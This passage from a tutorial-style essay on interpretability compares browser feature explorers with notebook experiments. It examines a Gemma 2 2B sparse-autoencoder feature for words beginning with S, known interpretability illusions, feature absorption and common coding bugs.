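Chanin and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test in code. They switched off the feature for a word's true letter and set the feature for a new letter to its usual level on words with that letter. Edits using the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, often changed the model's answer, but the answer switched completely for some words and not at all for others. One prompt is therefore too few, since someone who tried only "dog" could have concluded either that the edit works or that it does nothing.

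The last step is to generate an attribution graph for a prompt such as "sailor has the first letter:", which takes the site a few seconds. Lin notes that graphs for this model use transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. Transcoders have their own separately numbered features, so feature 6510 cannot appear in the graph. The learner may find a transcoder feature that responds to S, but should not count it as evidence about feature 6510 without a separate comparison.

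Software also trims the graph to make it readable. By default, the library documented in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and the arrows that account for 98%. A feature missing from the graph may have had no influence, or it may have fallen just below the cutoff.

### What a careful user can conclude

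Suppose the five test words come out as the first-letter explanation predicts, and most of the weaker examples fit too. A careful user could then write: "In Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 of this layer 3 SAE responds to many tokens that begin with S, and its automatic label is wrong." This is a modest claim, but it corrects the published label and gives a colleague something definite to check. It leaves a good deal untested:

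- How many S tokens the feature misses, and whether they have anything in common. The firing rate suggests there could be many.
- How often it fires on tokens that do not begin with S, over all 81,000 firings instead of the few dozen on the page.
- Whether capitals, code and other languages behave like lowercase English.
- Whether another feature in the same SAE detects S as well or better.
- Whether the model needs this feature to name the first letter. Steering shows at most that adding the direction can change the answer, so this would take an ablation.

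The first two items require a large set of words with known first letters and a count of hits and misses. Collecting those counts by hand in a text box would take days.

### The case for learning this way

A learner could instead spend the same hour looking at forty features, at 90 seconds each. No beginner working in a notebook gets through that many in their first hour, and many would spend part of it installing software, whereas Neuronpedia requires "no setup and no GPU". Forty features are enough to learn what is ordinary, so the learner will notice that a firing rate of 1.7% is high, which they couldn't tell from one feature alone.

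An explorer also shows conflicting evidence on one screen. A learner can see a label about scientific theories beside a list of promoted words that all begin with S, even if they weren't looking for a contradiction. In a notebook, they would see the promoted words only if they or the exercise's author had written code to print them.

Browser explorers also make features easier to share. Each dashboard has its own link, so a student can send a teacher the exact feature that puzzles them, and a class can discuss the same one. People using notebooks often first have to check that they loaded the same model, layer and SAE.

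Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note from Anthropic, that this kind of looking is real scientific work. Mature sciences can rely on summary numbers, they argue, because researchers already know which few hypotheses to compare and trust their measures. Interpretability researchers have neither advantage, and it is still unclear whether it even makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. A single number discards most of the data, and in a young field nobody knows whether it discarded the important part. Their group once tested a change to SAE training that looked promising on the summary statistics, and they didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features.

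Olah and Jermyn also propose a standard for trusting an observation, which they call the signal of structure. An observation meets it if its pattern is too detailed to be noise and cannot have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope easily meet this standard, and would be convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

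The best argument against explorers is that a dashboard often fails that standard. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image. The examples at the top of a dashboard have a similar problem. The site picked the twenty strongest out of tens of thousands, so they may look tidy because of that selection, or because the text collection contains many documents of one kind. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

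A learner who glances at forty dashboards forms forty opinions and usually never learns which were wrong, whereas Hooke had years to find out which of his observations held up. If Nanda is right that people learn from being corrected, browsing this way could teach learners to name features quickly and confidently without making the names any better. More browsing would not help. At forty features an hour, getting through this one SAE would take about 410 hours. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, call comprehensive exploration intractable and add that the maps people use to get an overview can place unrelated features side by side.

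Nobody has measured how much learners gain from an hour like this. Olah and Jermyn are experienced researchers who already know what an artefact looks like, and they were writing about how to do research, not how to teach it. The objection seems right about browsing but much weaker about the test box, where learners can see within seconds that a guess is wrong. So how learners spend the hour probably matters more than how many features they examine.

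### Three habits for the hour

The first habit is to predict a feature's label before seeing it. The learner covers the label, reads the examples and writes a label of their own. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive article, uses a similar order. Readers click on an unlabelled neuron and see its examples before its label. Teachers can arrange this for any feature, since Neuronpedia lets them switch off the explanation in an embedded dashboard. But the automatic label should not serve as the answer key, because a student's label can be more accurate, as "starts with S" is for feature 6510. It is better to check the student's label against new test sentences.

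Another is to sample features at random. Featured examples and search results favour features that somebody could already describe. Neuronpedia has a "Jump to Random" button, and a learner who wants to stay within one SAE can type in a random number from 0 to 16,383. Suppose they examine twenty random features and find a convincing description for twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the SAE's features they could describe runs from about 36% to 81%, which is very wide but still more informative than any number of hand-picked successes. Random sampling also gives them practice at writing "I don't know what this does".

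The third is to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, and to write it down before running the test. Almost any result would fit "This feature is related to S", so a better prediction is "It will fire on at least 18 of the first 20 S words in today's newspaper, and on at most one of 20 other words." Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set themselves a stricter standard, which is to write a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters. A beginner can do the same in plain English by writing a rule that a classmate could apply to a new sentence without seeing the dashboard. If the feature then fires on only 13 of the 20 S words, the seven misses need explaining, and they are a better starting point for the next experiment than the 13 hits.

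## How an explorer can convince a learner of something false

The seven missed S words in the last example are useful because the learner had predicted something else. Someone who reads a dashboard without making a prediction can pick up a false belief and never see evidence against it, since a page about one feature rarely includes a comparison. Researchers have shown several such beliefs to be false, mostly by running the missing comparison.

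### The pull of a clear picture

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a vivid graphic can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it depicts the network incorrectly. One of their examples is saliency maps, which Olah and Jermyn also warn about. Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's weights to random values, which destroys everything it has learned, and many of the maps hardly changed. The maps often looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the network. People notice edges too, so the maps looked right to them.

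Another example, closer to a feature dashboard, is a single neuron that researchers found in a text-predicting network in 2017. It tracked whether the text was positive or negative, and the finding became well known. Others later removed the neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels, and to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For the S feature, one such hypothesis is that removing feature 6510 would lower the model's accuracy on the first letters of S words more than removing an unrelated feature would. Their paper argues from case studies and predates the use of SAEs on language models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that researchers who intervene on models now state refutable hypotheses more often, though many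 of these are still weak.

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more about two tools that chart how each input affects a model's predictions. The participants trusted the charts too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These were professionals using Python packages, so over-trust is not limited to beginners or to websites.

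### Strongest examples with a pattern that isn't general

If a feature's ten strongest examples out of many thousands of texts share a theme, most people will conclude that the feature detects that theme, because coincidence seems unlikely.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this inference on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and listed the ten sentences from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". Those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase,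 a pocket or a coat. Each list would support a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the strongest examples of anything.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
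|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw from the collection | 29 | 14% |

Nobody had reason to think the random directions stood for a concept, yet their strongest examples looked as meaningful as those of real neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore resemble each other. Another collection of sentences fills a different region, so it has different sentences at its edge. Across the four collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

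The study used small samples and looked at neurons in an old model, not SAE features, so its percentages may not carry over. But dashboards still show a short ranked list of examples, usually from one collection of text. That arrangement fooled the annotators, and it could mislead people about SAE features too.

Neuronpedia's makers have warned that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead, and have added live tests to the site. A learner can check a label by pasting in several kinds of text the dashboard did not use, such as a recipe, a court report, a page of dialogue and some code. A single page from a novel would have been enough to cast doubt on the label "song titles" for neuron 221.

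### Labels that fail on new text

An automatic label such as "days of the week" is short and specific, and a reader who has seen it will tend to interpret the examples to fit it. Some labels also come with a score, which makes them look tested.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They randomly sampled 300 labels from the top-scoring 0.6% of about 300,000. For each label, they checked whether the neuron fired on sentences containing words that fit the label. They then searched a large body of text for other words on which the neuron fired and checked whether those words fit the label too.

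On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the cases that fit its label, and only 50% of the cases where it fired fit the label. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, because it treats the label as a prediction about the neuron.) The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labeled "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

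These labels had excellent scores because GPT-4 calculated each score from ten texts, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half the cases it names, but this lowers the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

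Newer tests are better in one respect, because a label that fits only a feature's strongest examples would lose points. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini label 200 random features from each of several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. A second copy of the model read each label and guessed whether the feature fired on each of 100 new texts. The feature fired on half of them, at varying strengths. With labels from ordinary SAEs, the guesses were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

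But the other half were random texts that didn't activate the feature, and random texts seldom contain near misses. The false "2001" label would probably pass this test too. So 90% doesn't mean that a label is right about 90% of the cases it describes. These two studies also used different tests, so they can't be used to measure how much labels have improved since 2023.

A learner can cover this gap by listing the members of the category the label names and typing in each one. For "days of the week", that means all seven days and a few near misses such as "January" and "weekend". Even a feature with a fair label may skip some members because a more specific feature responds to them instead, so one missing day isn't enough to reject the label.

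### Convincing features in networks that have learned nothing

Even if a feature passes these checks, with a consistent pattern and a label that works on new text, the model may not have learned the concept. Researchers can test whether passing is evidence of learning by building the same dashboards for an untrained network, which can't have learned anything.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then judge from the label alone whether the words marked in a text were ones where the feature fired. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored relatively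 poorly only in the smaller models.

In a second comparison, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. The labels then scored close to chance, which helps explain the result. A network with random weights still receives the same list of numbers every time "course" appears, and if the random layers preserve that regularity, an SAE can find a feature for the word. The features from random networks did tend to fire on one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, did not respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

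Heap and colleagues argue that a good average label score doesn't show that an SAE's features came from learning. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. The difference in range also gives a learner something to look for. The GPT-2 feature for "course" in the previous section is the sort that could come from a random network. The S feature is better evidence of learning because "sailor", "sugar" and "Snyder" are unrelated tokens until a model learns what they share. Even so, the model may have stored first letters in the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, in which case the later layers only passed them along.

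Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In their closest imitation of a normal SAE, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay near there throughout training. The labels for this SAE's features led to correct guesses 87% of the time, against 90% for normal SAEs. It also did about as well as normal SAEs in a test of editing facts, such as which country Paris is in.

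This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because "near" was a loose requirement. The direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction of length 1 that just meets this limit can have a newly learned part of length 0.6. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a learned part of length 0.6 is a lot of information. Results were mostly worse when the study fixed a component completely. With the encoder frozen at random values, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that narrower reading.

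Code-based methods can mislead a learner in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found "active" brain regions because it ran many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the classifiers did much better than chance at every layer. But when the team repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' results at any layer.

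The trained model did perform better on some other tasks. The classifiers identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In a small Pythia model, the final layers represented the locations of places better than copies with random layers did. The comparison can therefore distinguish between findings rather than reject them all.

It is also simple to calculate. If a researcher analyses *B* random copies and *k* of them score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

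p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 copies matches the real model, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. These classifiers train quickly, so a beginner could run the whole test in a notebook. Repeating it for SAE features takes much longer because every random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre chip to train each one. A learner in a browser can only do a rougher check, which is to ask whether a single word could explain the feature and then try synonyms and other words that fit the label.

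### Features that respond to a concept but do not steer towards it

When a feature's top examples on a dashboard all contain the word "primary" and the words it promotes are "PRIMARY", "Primary" and "primary", two separate pieces of evidence seem to agree. A learner will reasonably expect turning the feature up to make the model write about primary things.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this agreement is usually a bad sign for steering. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and gave each feature two scores. For the input score, they used activations stored on Neuronpedia to find the tokens that most strongly activated the feature, then measured what share of them were also among its top 20 promoted words. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", turned the feature up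 strongly, and measured how likely the model became to write one of the promoted words next.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, the pattern was reversed. The "primary" feature, in layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Given the prompt "She saw a", steering moderately with this feature produced a sentence about a teacher, and steering strongly produced "school school school". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair" but had an input score of zero. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

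The model produced the string of "school"s as if the previous word had been "primary", so the feature did affect the output, though not in the way its dashboard suggests. A failed steering run therefore doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Feature 6510 is in layer 3, where low output scores are normal, and it could still help the model answer questions about spelling even if turning it up never produces a story full of S words.

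Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better on a standard benchmark. That figure compares their results with another team's published scores. Their own unfiltered runs scored higher than those, so the gain from filtering was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. Choosing better features helps, but a striking demonstration of steering is little evidence that steering is the best way to control a model.

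*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most closely associated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering. It reports that features pointing in similar directions often steer about equally well. A learner who finds one that works has therefore not shown that it is the model's only feature for the concept, or even its main one.

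In the browser, the learner can quickly test a feature by steering with it at several strengths from a neutral opening, along with the usual comparison to an unrelated feature. If the outputs become repetitive before the concept appears, the feature is a poor choice for steering, whatever its examples look like.

### Graphs of a substitute model

An attribution graph is persuasive because it reads like an explanation. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is how a person might work out the answer, and the graph ends with the word the model produced.

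The features in the graph, however, belong to a substitute model built from transcoders. These imitate the original computation imperfectly, so the software adds the difference back as an error term. Suppose a layer's true output is (3, 1) and the transcoder produces (2.4, 1). The missing (0.6, 0) enters the graph as an error node, which can have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't explain what produced it. The graph can therefore match the model's answer exactly even when part of that answer comes from unexplained error nodes. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it doesn't show why the model attended to "Dallas".

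Software that trims a graph for readability can also mislead a learner. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which an input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A diagram containing only A predicts the output correctly every time, and so does one containing only B. Running the system normally won't reveal what either one leaves out, so a researcher has to intervene. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the diagram containing only B predicts 0. Similarly, a trimmed graph may show one complete path to the output and omit another that would have been enough by itself.

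The case against graphs rests on how the software builds them and on a toy example. Unlike the other cases in this section, it has no figures for how often a graph misleads its readers. The right way to check a graph is to change its features with the tool Anthropic released alongside the graphs, preferably using several wordings of the prompt and other cities. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) had already warned about simplified versions of a model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing explanations on altered inputs and on data held back from the original analysis.

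### Which errors the browser makes likelier

Writing code does not protect anyone from these mistakes. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study found that each was partly right, and that the methods of the first two had made their results impossible to compare. Specialists also disagree about what counts as an error. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that a form of activation patching can create illusions by switching on pathways the model does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. A beginner who copies a patching notebook will probably not know about this dispute.

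A browser explorer probably makes some errors more common, although no known study has counted them. The clearest case is mistakes about strongest examples and labels, because the page shows both before the learner has made any decision. In a notebook, the learner has to choose a collection of text and write or run a line that ranks the results, which may prompt them to consider another collection. A notebook that just embeds the dashboard doesn't have this advantage.

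Searching by label is even riskier, because a search for "deception" can return features whose labels wrongly mention it. If all 64 million features in Gemma Scope 2 had labels and only one in 100,000 wrongly mentioned deception, about 640 mislabeled features could appear in the results, and the learner would see the best matches first.

Testing many ideas quickly can also mislead a learner. Suppose a learner forms a false idea about each of forty features in an hour and gives each idea one quick test that a false idea passes 5% of the time. On average two will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The learner is most likely to show a colleague the ideas that passed. Someone running a loop in a notebook can make the same mistake thousands of times faster, but a beginner is more likely to make it by clicking through an explorer.

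The browser's main fault with random networks is that it gives the learner no good way to check what they see. It may even help the learner check steering results, since they can try a second prompt or an unrelated feature in seconds. Attribution graphs come from much the same software in a browser or a notebook, so the risk depends more on whether the learner tests the graph by changing a feature than on where the graph appears.

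Browsing is still a reasonable way to find hypotheses, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements for that reason. The mistake is to treat a hypothesis as a result. A teacher could find out how often learners do this by mixing dashboards from an untrained network with dashboards from a trained one and asking students which features a model had learned. The results from Heap and colleagues suggest that many students would do badly, at least on features that respond to a single word.

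## Investigating the same feature in a notebook

The browser investigation of feature 6510 could not show how many S words the feature misses or whether the model needs it to name a word's first letter. A learner who can write basic Python can get good answers to both questions in a notebook in an afternoon.

### The experiment in code

The learner runs the model on a list of words, records how strongly the feature fires on each, and counts the results. In the sketch below, the function names come from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, and the phrases in plain English stand for code the learner has to write.

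```
model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res",
    sae_id="layer_3/width_16k/average_l0_59")
sae.use_error_term = True
key = sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name + ".hook_sae_acts_post"

for word, starts_with_s in word_list:
    tokens = model.to_tokens(a sentence containing " " + word)
    position = place of the word's token in the sentence
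    _, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
    fires = cache[key][0, position, 6510] > threshold
    store word, starts_with_s, fires

precision = S words that fire / all words that fire
recall    = S words that fire / all S words
```

The first lines load Gemma 2 2B and the SAE used in the browser investigation. The SAE's name includes its average number of active features per token, which is 59. The error-term setting adds back whatever is lost in the SAE's copy of the model's activations, so that inserting the copy does not change the model's behaviour.

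The learner might collect 12,000 words that the model reads as single tokens, 2,000 of them beginning with S. They use 80% of the list to make decisions, such as where to set the threshold, and keep the other 20% for the final count. Zero is a natural threshold because this SAE already sets weak values to zero. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

### What a dashboard leaves out

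Here is an invented result for the 2,400 words in the final count.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with S | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Begins with another letter | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

Precision is 300 out of 310, or 97%. Recall is 300 out of 400, or 75%. When the feature fires, the word almost always begins with S, but the feature misses one S word in four.

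A dashboard takes all its examples from the "fires" column. Someone who reads twenty typical ones will see about nineteen S words and perhaps one exception, which gives a fair idea of the precision. The 100 missed words appear nowhere on the page. If the list had contained 4,000 S words and the feature had still fired on only those 300, recall would be 7.5% and the dashboard would look the same. To find the misses, someone has to start from a list of S words and check each one. The browser's test box allows this, but someone who tries only a few words can easily miss the problem. At 75% recall, the feature has about a 24% chance of firing on all of five randomly chosen S words.

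Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of words in the list. In the invented list, one word in six begins with S, and the feature fires wrongly on 0.5% of the others. If only 4% of words began with S, a list of 10,000 would contain 400 S words and 9,600 others. At the same error rate, the feature would fire wrongly on 48 words, and precision would fall to 86%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The invented feature scores 0.85, and the real feature 6510 scored 0.81 when Chanin and colleagues tested it. A score of 0.81 could mean 97% precision and 70% recall or the reverse, but neither can be below 68%. So the feature misses at most about a third of the S words on their list, which is better than its firing rate on the dashboard suggested. The guess that 4% of tokens begin with S may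 have been too high. A word list also includes each word only once, while running text repeats common words, so recall would be lower in running text if the feature tends to miss common words.

### A probe and a random direction

One way to judge a recall of 75% is to compare it with that of a linear probe, the kind of classifier that Chanin and colleagues used to find feature 6510. A probe learns a single direction and predicts "S" for any activation far enough along it. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes at recognising first letters.

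The probe has an advantage because it was trained on labels and the SAE was not, but it can still help explain individual misses. If the probe also fails on a word, the activation may not contain the first letter in a readable form. If the probe succeeds where the feature doesn't activate, the activation contains the information but the feature doesn't capture it. Suppose the probe in the invented example gets 390 of the 400 S words right, including 92 of the 100 that the feature missed. Most of the misses then come from the SAE rather than from information missing in the activations.

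The learner has to score the probe on words it was not trained on. The probe has 2,304 weights, one for each number in the activation, so with fewer than about 2,300 training words it can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones.

A random direction provides a low baseline. If the learner sets its threshold so that it also fires on 310 of the 2,400 words, about 52 of those should begin with S by chance, for a precision of 17% and a recall of 13%. Feature 6510 was found by searching 16,384 features, so a fairer comparison is with the best of 16,384 random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, that direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the probe. Feature 6510 has a similarity of about 0.6, so luck in the search cannot explain the match.

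### Removing the feature

The counts show what the feature responds to. To find out whether the model uses it, the learner takes a prompt such as "sailor has the first letter:", with a few worked examples before it, and sets the feature to zero on the word "sailor". Chanin and colleagues measured the effect with

*m* = score of the correct letter − average score of the other 25 letters,

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. If *m* falls much further than it does after removing an unrelated feature that fires about as strongly, the model was using feature 6510 on that word.

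SAELens includes an ablation example that learners can run with `run_with_hooks_with_saes`. It sets the chosen feature to zero at every token in the prompt. Here that would also affect any S words among the worked examples, so the learner should restrict the change to the position of the test word.

The result also depends on the word. Feature 6510 is already inactive on " short", so setting it to zero changes nothing. The model can still identify the first letter of "short", though a careless learner could conclude from this result that it can't.

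### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that a different feature, number 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction. Removing it lowered *m* by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When the team removed only the S component from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so the model had been using this feature to identify the word's first letter as S.

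Researchers have used the term "feature absorption" for when a general feature does not activate on some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature represents the general concept instead.

This happens because SAE training rewards low activity. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives a small example with the words "short" and "Sam". An SAE with one feature for S words and one for "short" needs three firings to represent both words, two for "short" and one for "Sam". If the "short" feature also carries the S direction, the S feature doesn't have to fire on "short", and two firings are enough. The reconstruction is just as accurate, so training favors the arrangement with fewer firings.

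Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for the penalty on total activity. Let *s* be the S direction and *h* the direction for everything else about "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation for "short" is then *s* + *h*. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The S feature fires on "short" with strength 1 − δ, and the "short" feature fires with strength 1 and writes *h* + δ*s*. The copy is

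(1 − δ)*s* + *h* + δ*s* = *s* + *h*,

which is perfect for every value of δ. Total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the S feature is completely silent. The proof lets the direction for "short" grow longer as it takes on *s*. Even if the SAE had to keep that direction at length 1, total activity would be about 1.41 with full absorption, compared with 2 without it.

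Absorption can also occur in a toy dataset with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. So absorption does not require anything unusual about spelling or Gemma.

To measure how common absorption is in real models, Chanin and colleagues identified the main feature or features for each letter. They then collected words on which all of these were inactive but the probe was right, and estimated the effect of removing each active feature. A word counted as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1.0 and its similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The evidence comes mainly from the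 removal test, because the similarity requirement is weak: unrelated directions often reach 0.02.

Absorption turned up in every SAE they tested, including more than 200 from Gemma Scope and some that they trained on two other models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

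Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, repeated the first-letter measurement on layer 12 SAEs and found an average rate of 3.2%. The rate was 12.7% in an SAE with 22 active features per token and 1.0% in one with 445. In the invented example, 3.2% of the probe's 390 correct words would be about 12, so absorption in this strict sense would explain only a small part of the 100 misses. The count is conservative, though, because it leaves out words where several features share the S direction and words where the main feature still fires weakly. A learner should not treat every miss as absorption. Lan and colleagues recommend checking a feature's recall and then using an intervention to find out whether absorption explains the failures.

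Some readers doubted that absorption is a fault. In the online discussion of the work by Chanin and colleagues, one reader suggested that a feature might really mean "starts with E, except for 'elephant'", in which case only the label is wrong. One reply was that the exceptions make the SAE harder to use, because an account of how the model spells then needs the main feature plus a long list of specific ones. Joseph Bloom, a co-author, stressed that the finding is about "how SAEs obscure how models work", not about how models work. That seems right, since the probe reads the letter from the same activations without trouble. Relabelling the feature also helps a learner very little, because nobody can guess from the label which words are exceptions.

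Newer SAEs have less absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) found the best scores in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. *C²R* (2026) lowered its absorption score from about 0.20 to 0.04 by adding a penalty in training, although a rival method had already reached 0.06. Researchers also use "absorption" in several senses, so anyone who claims to have reduced it has to specify which one. *HiPACE* (2026) separates three, including whether the SAE has any direction for the general concept and whether its features skip part of the concept.

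### Choices the learner now has to make

An empty notebook leaves all of these decisions to the learner, who may make some of them without noticing.

- Which S words to include. Everyday English words may give a different recall from the whole vocabulary, which also has fragments, names and capitals.
- Which other words to include. Ten wrong firings on random words are more worrying than ten on near misses such as "city" and "basket".
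- What text to put around the word. Chanin and colleagues used spelling prompts, and an ordinary sentence could give different results.
- How many features to count. For the letter L, using both the capital and the lowercase feature raises the F1 score by about 0.08.
- Where to set the threshold, and whether to fix it before looking at the final words.
- Which comparison would change the conclusion, and which unrelated feature to remove as a control.

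No error message appears if the learner chooses badly.

### Bugs that look like findings

The dangerous bugs also run without an error and produce a plausible number.

| Bug | Typical symptom | False finding it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the wrong layer | Poor copies, and an average far from 59 active features per token | "The feature misses many S words" |
| No space before the word | Words split into more tokens than expected | "The feature fails on longer words" |
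| Including the first token | Enormous values that are the same for every sentence | "This feature matters everywhere" |
| Counting padding | Results that change with the batch size | "The feature is rare", or a false difference between two groups |
| Mismatched normalisation | Poor copies even though the layer is correct | "This SAE has severe absorption" |

Layer mistakes are easy to make because each layer has an input and an output. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists an older and a newer name for each: `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_in` for the input, and `hook_resid_post` and `hook_out` for the output. This SAE needs the output of layer 3, but activations one layer away may be similar enough to give a believable recall of, say, 60%. The sketch avoids the mistake by reading the correct name from the SAE's settings.

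The space before a word matters because " sailor" and "sailor" are different inputs to the model. Without the space, a word in the middle of a sentence may break into pieces, and the code may then read a piece that does not begin with S.

The first token of a text has abnormally large activations in many models. TransformerLens usually puts a special start marker there, and one of SAELens's examples skips that position before counting active features. If a learner takes the feature's highest value anywhere in the sentence and the feature fires on the marker, the feature will seem to fire on every word. Recall will then be 100%, and only the low precision will reveal the bug.

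Padding is filler that code adds to short sentences so it can process a batch together. If half the positions in a batch are padding and the feature never fires there, a true firing rate of 1.7% will appear as 0.85%. If the S words are in shorter sentences than the other words, the two groups will have different amounts of padding, which can look like a difference between letters.

Normalisation problems come from the weight adjustments in TransformerLens's older loading function. According to SAELens, most SAEs were trained on unaltered activations and may not work on altered ones, so the sketch uses the "no processing" version. For the newer loader, the TransformerLens advice is to call `enable_compatibility_mode` if older code depends on the adjustments. A learner who adds that line to get an old notebook working may end up giving the SAE altered activations again.

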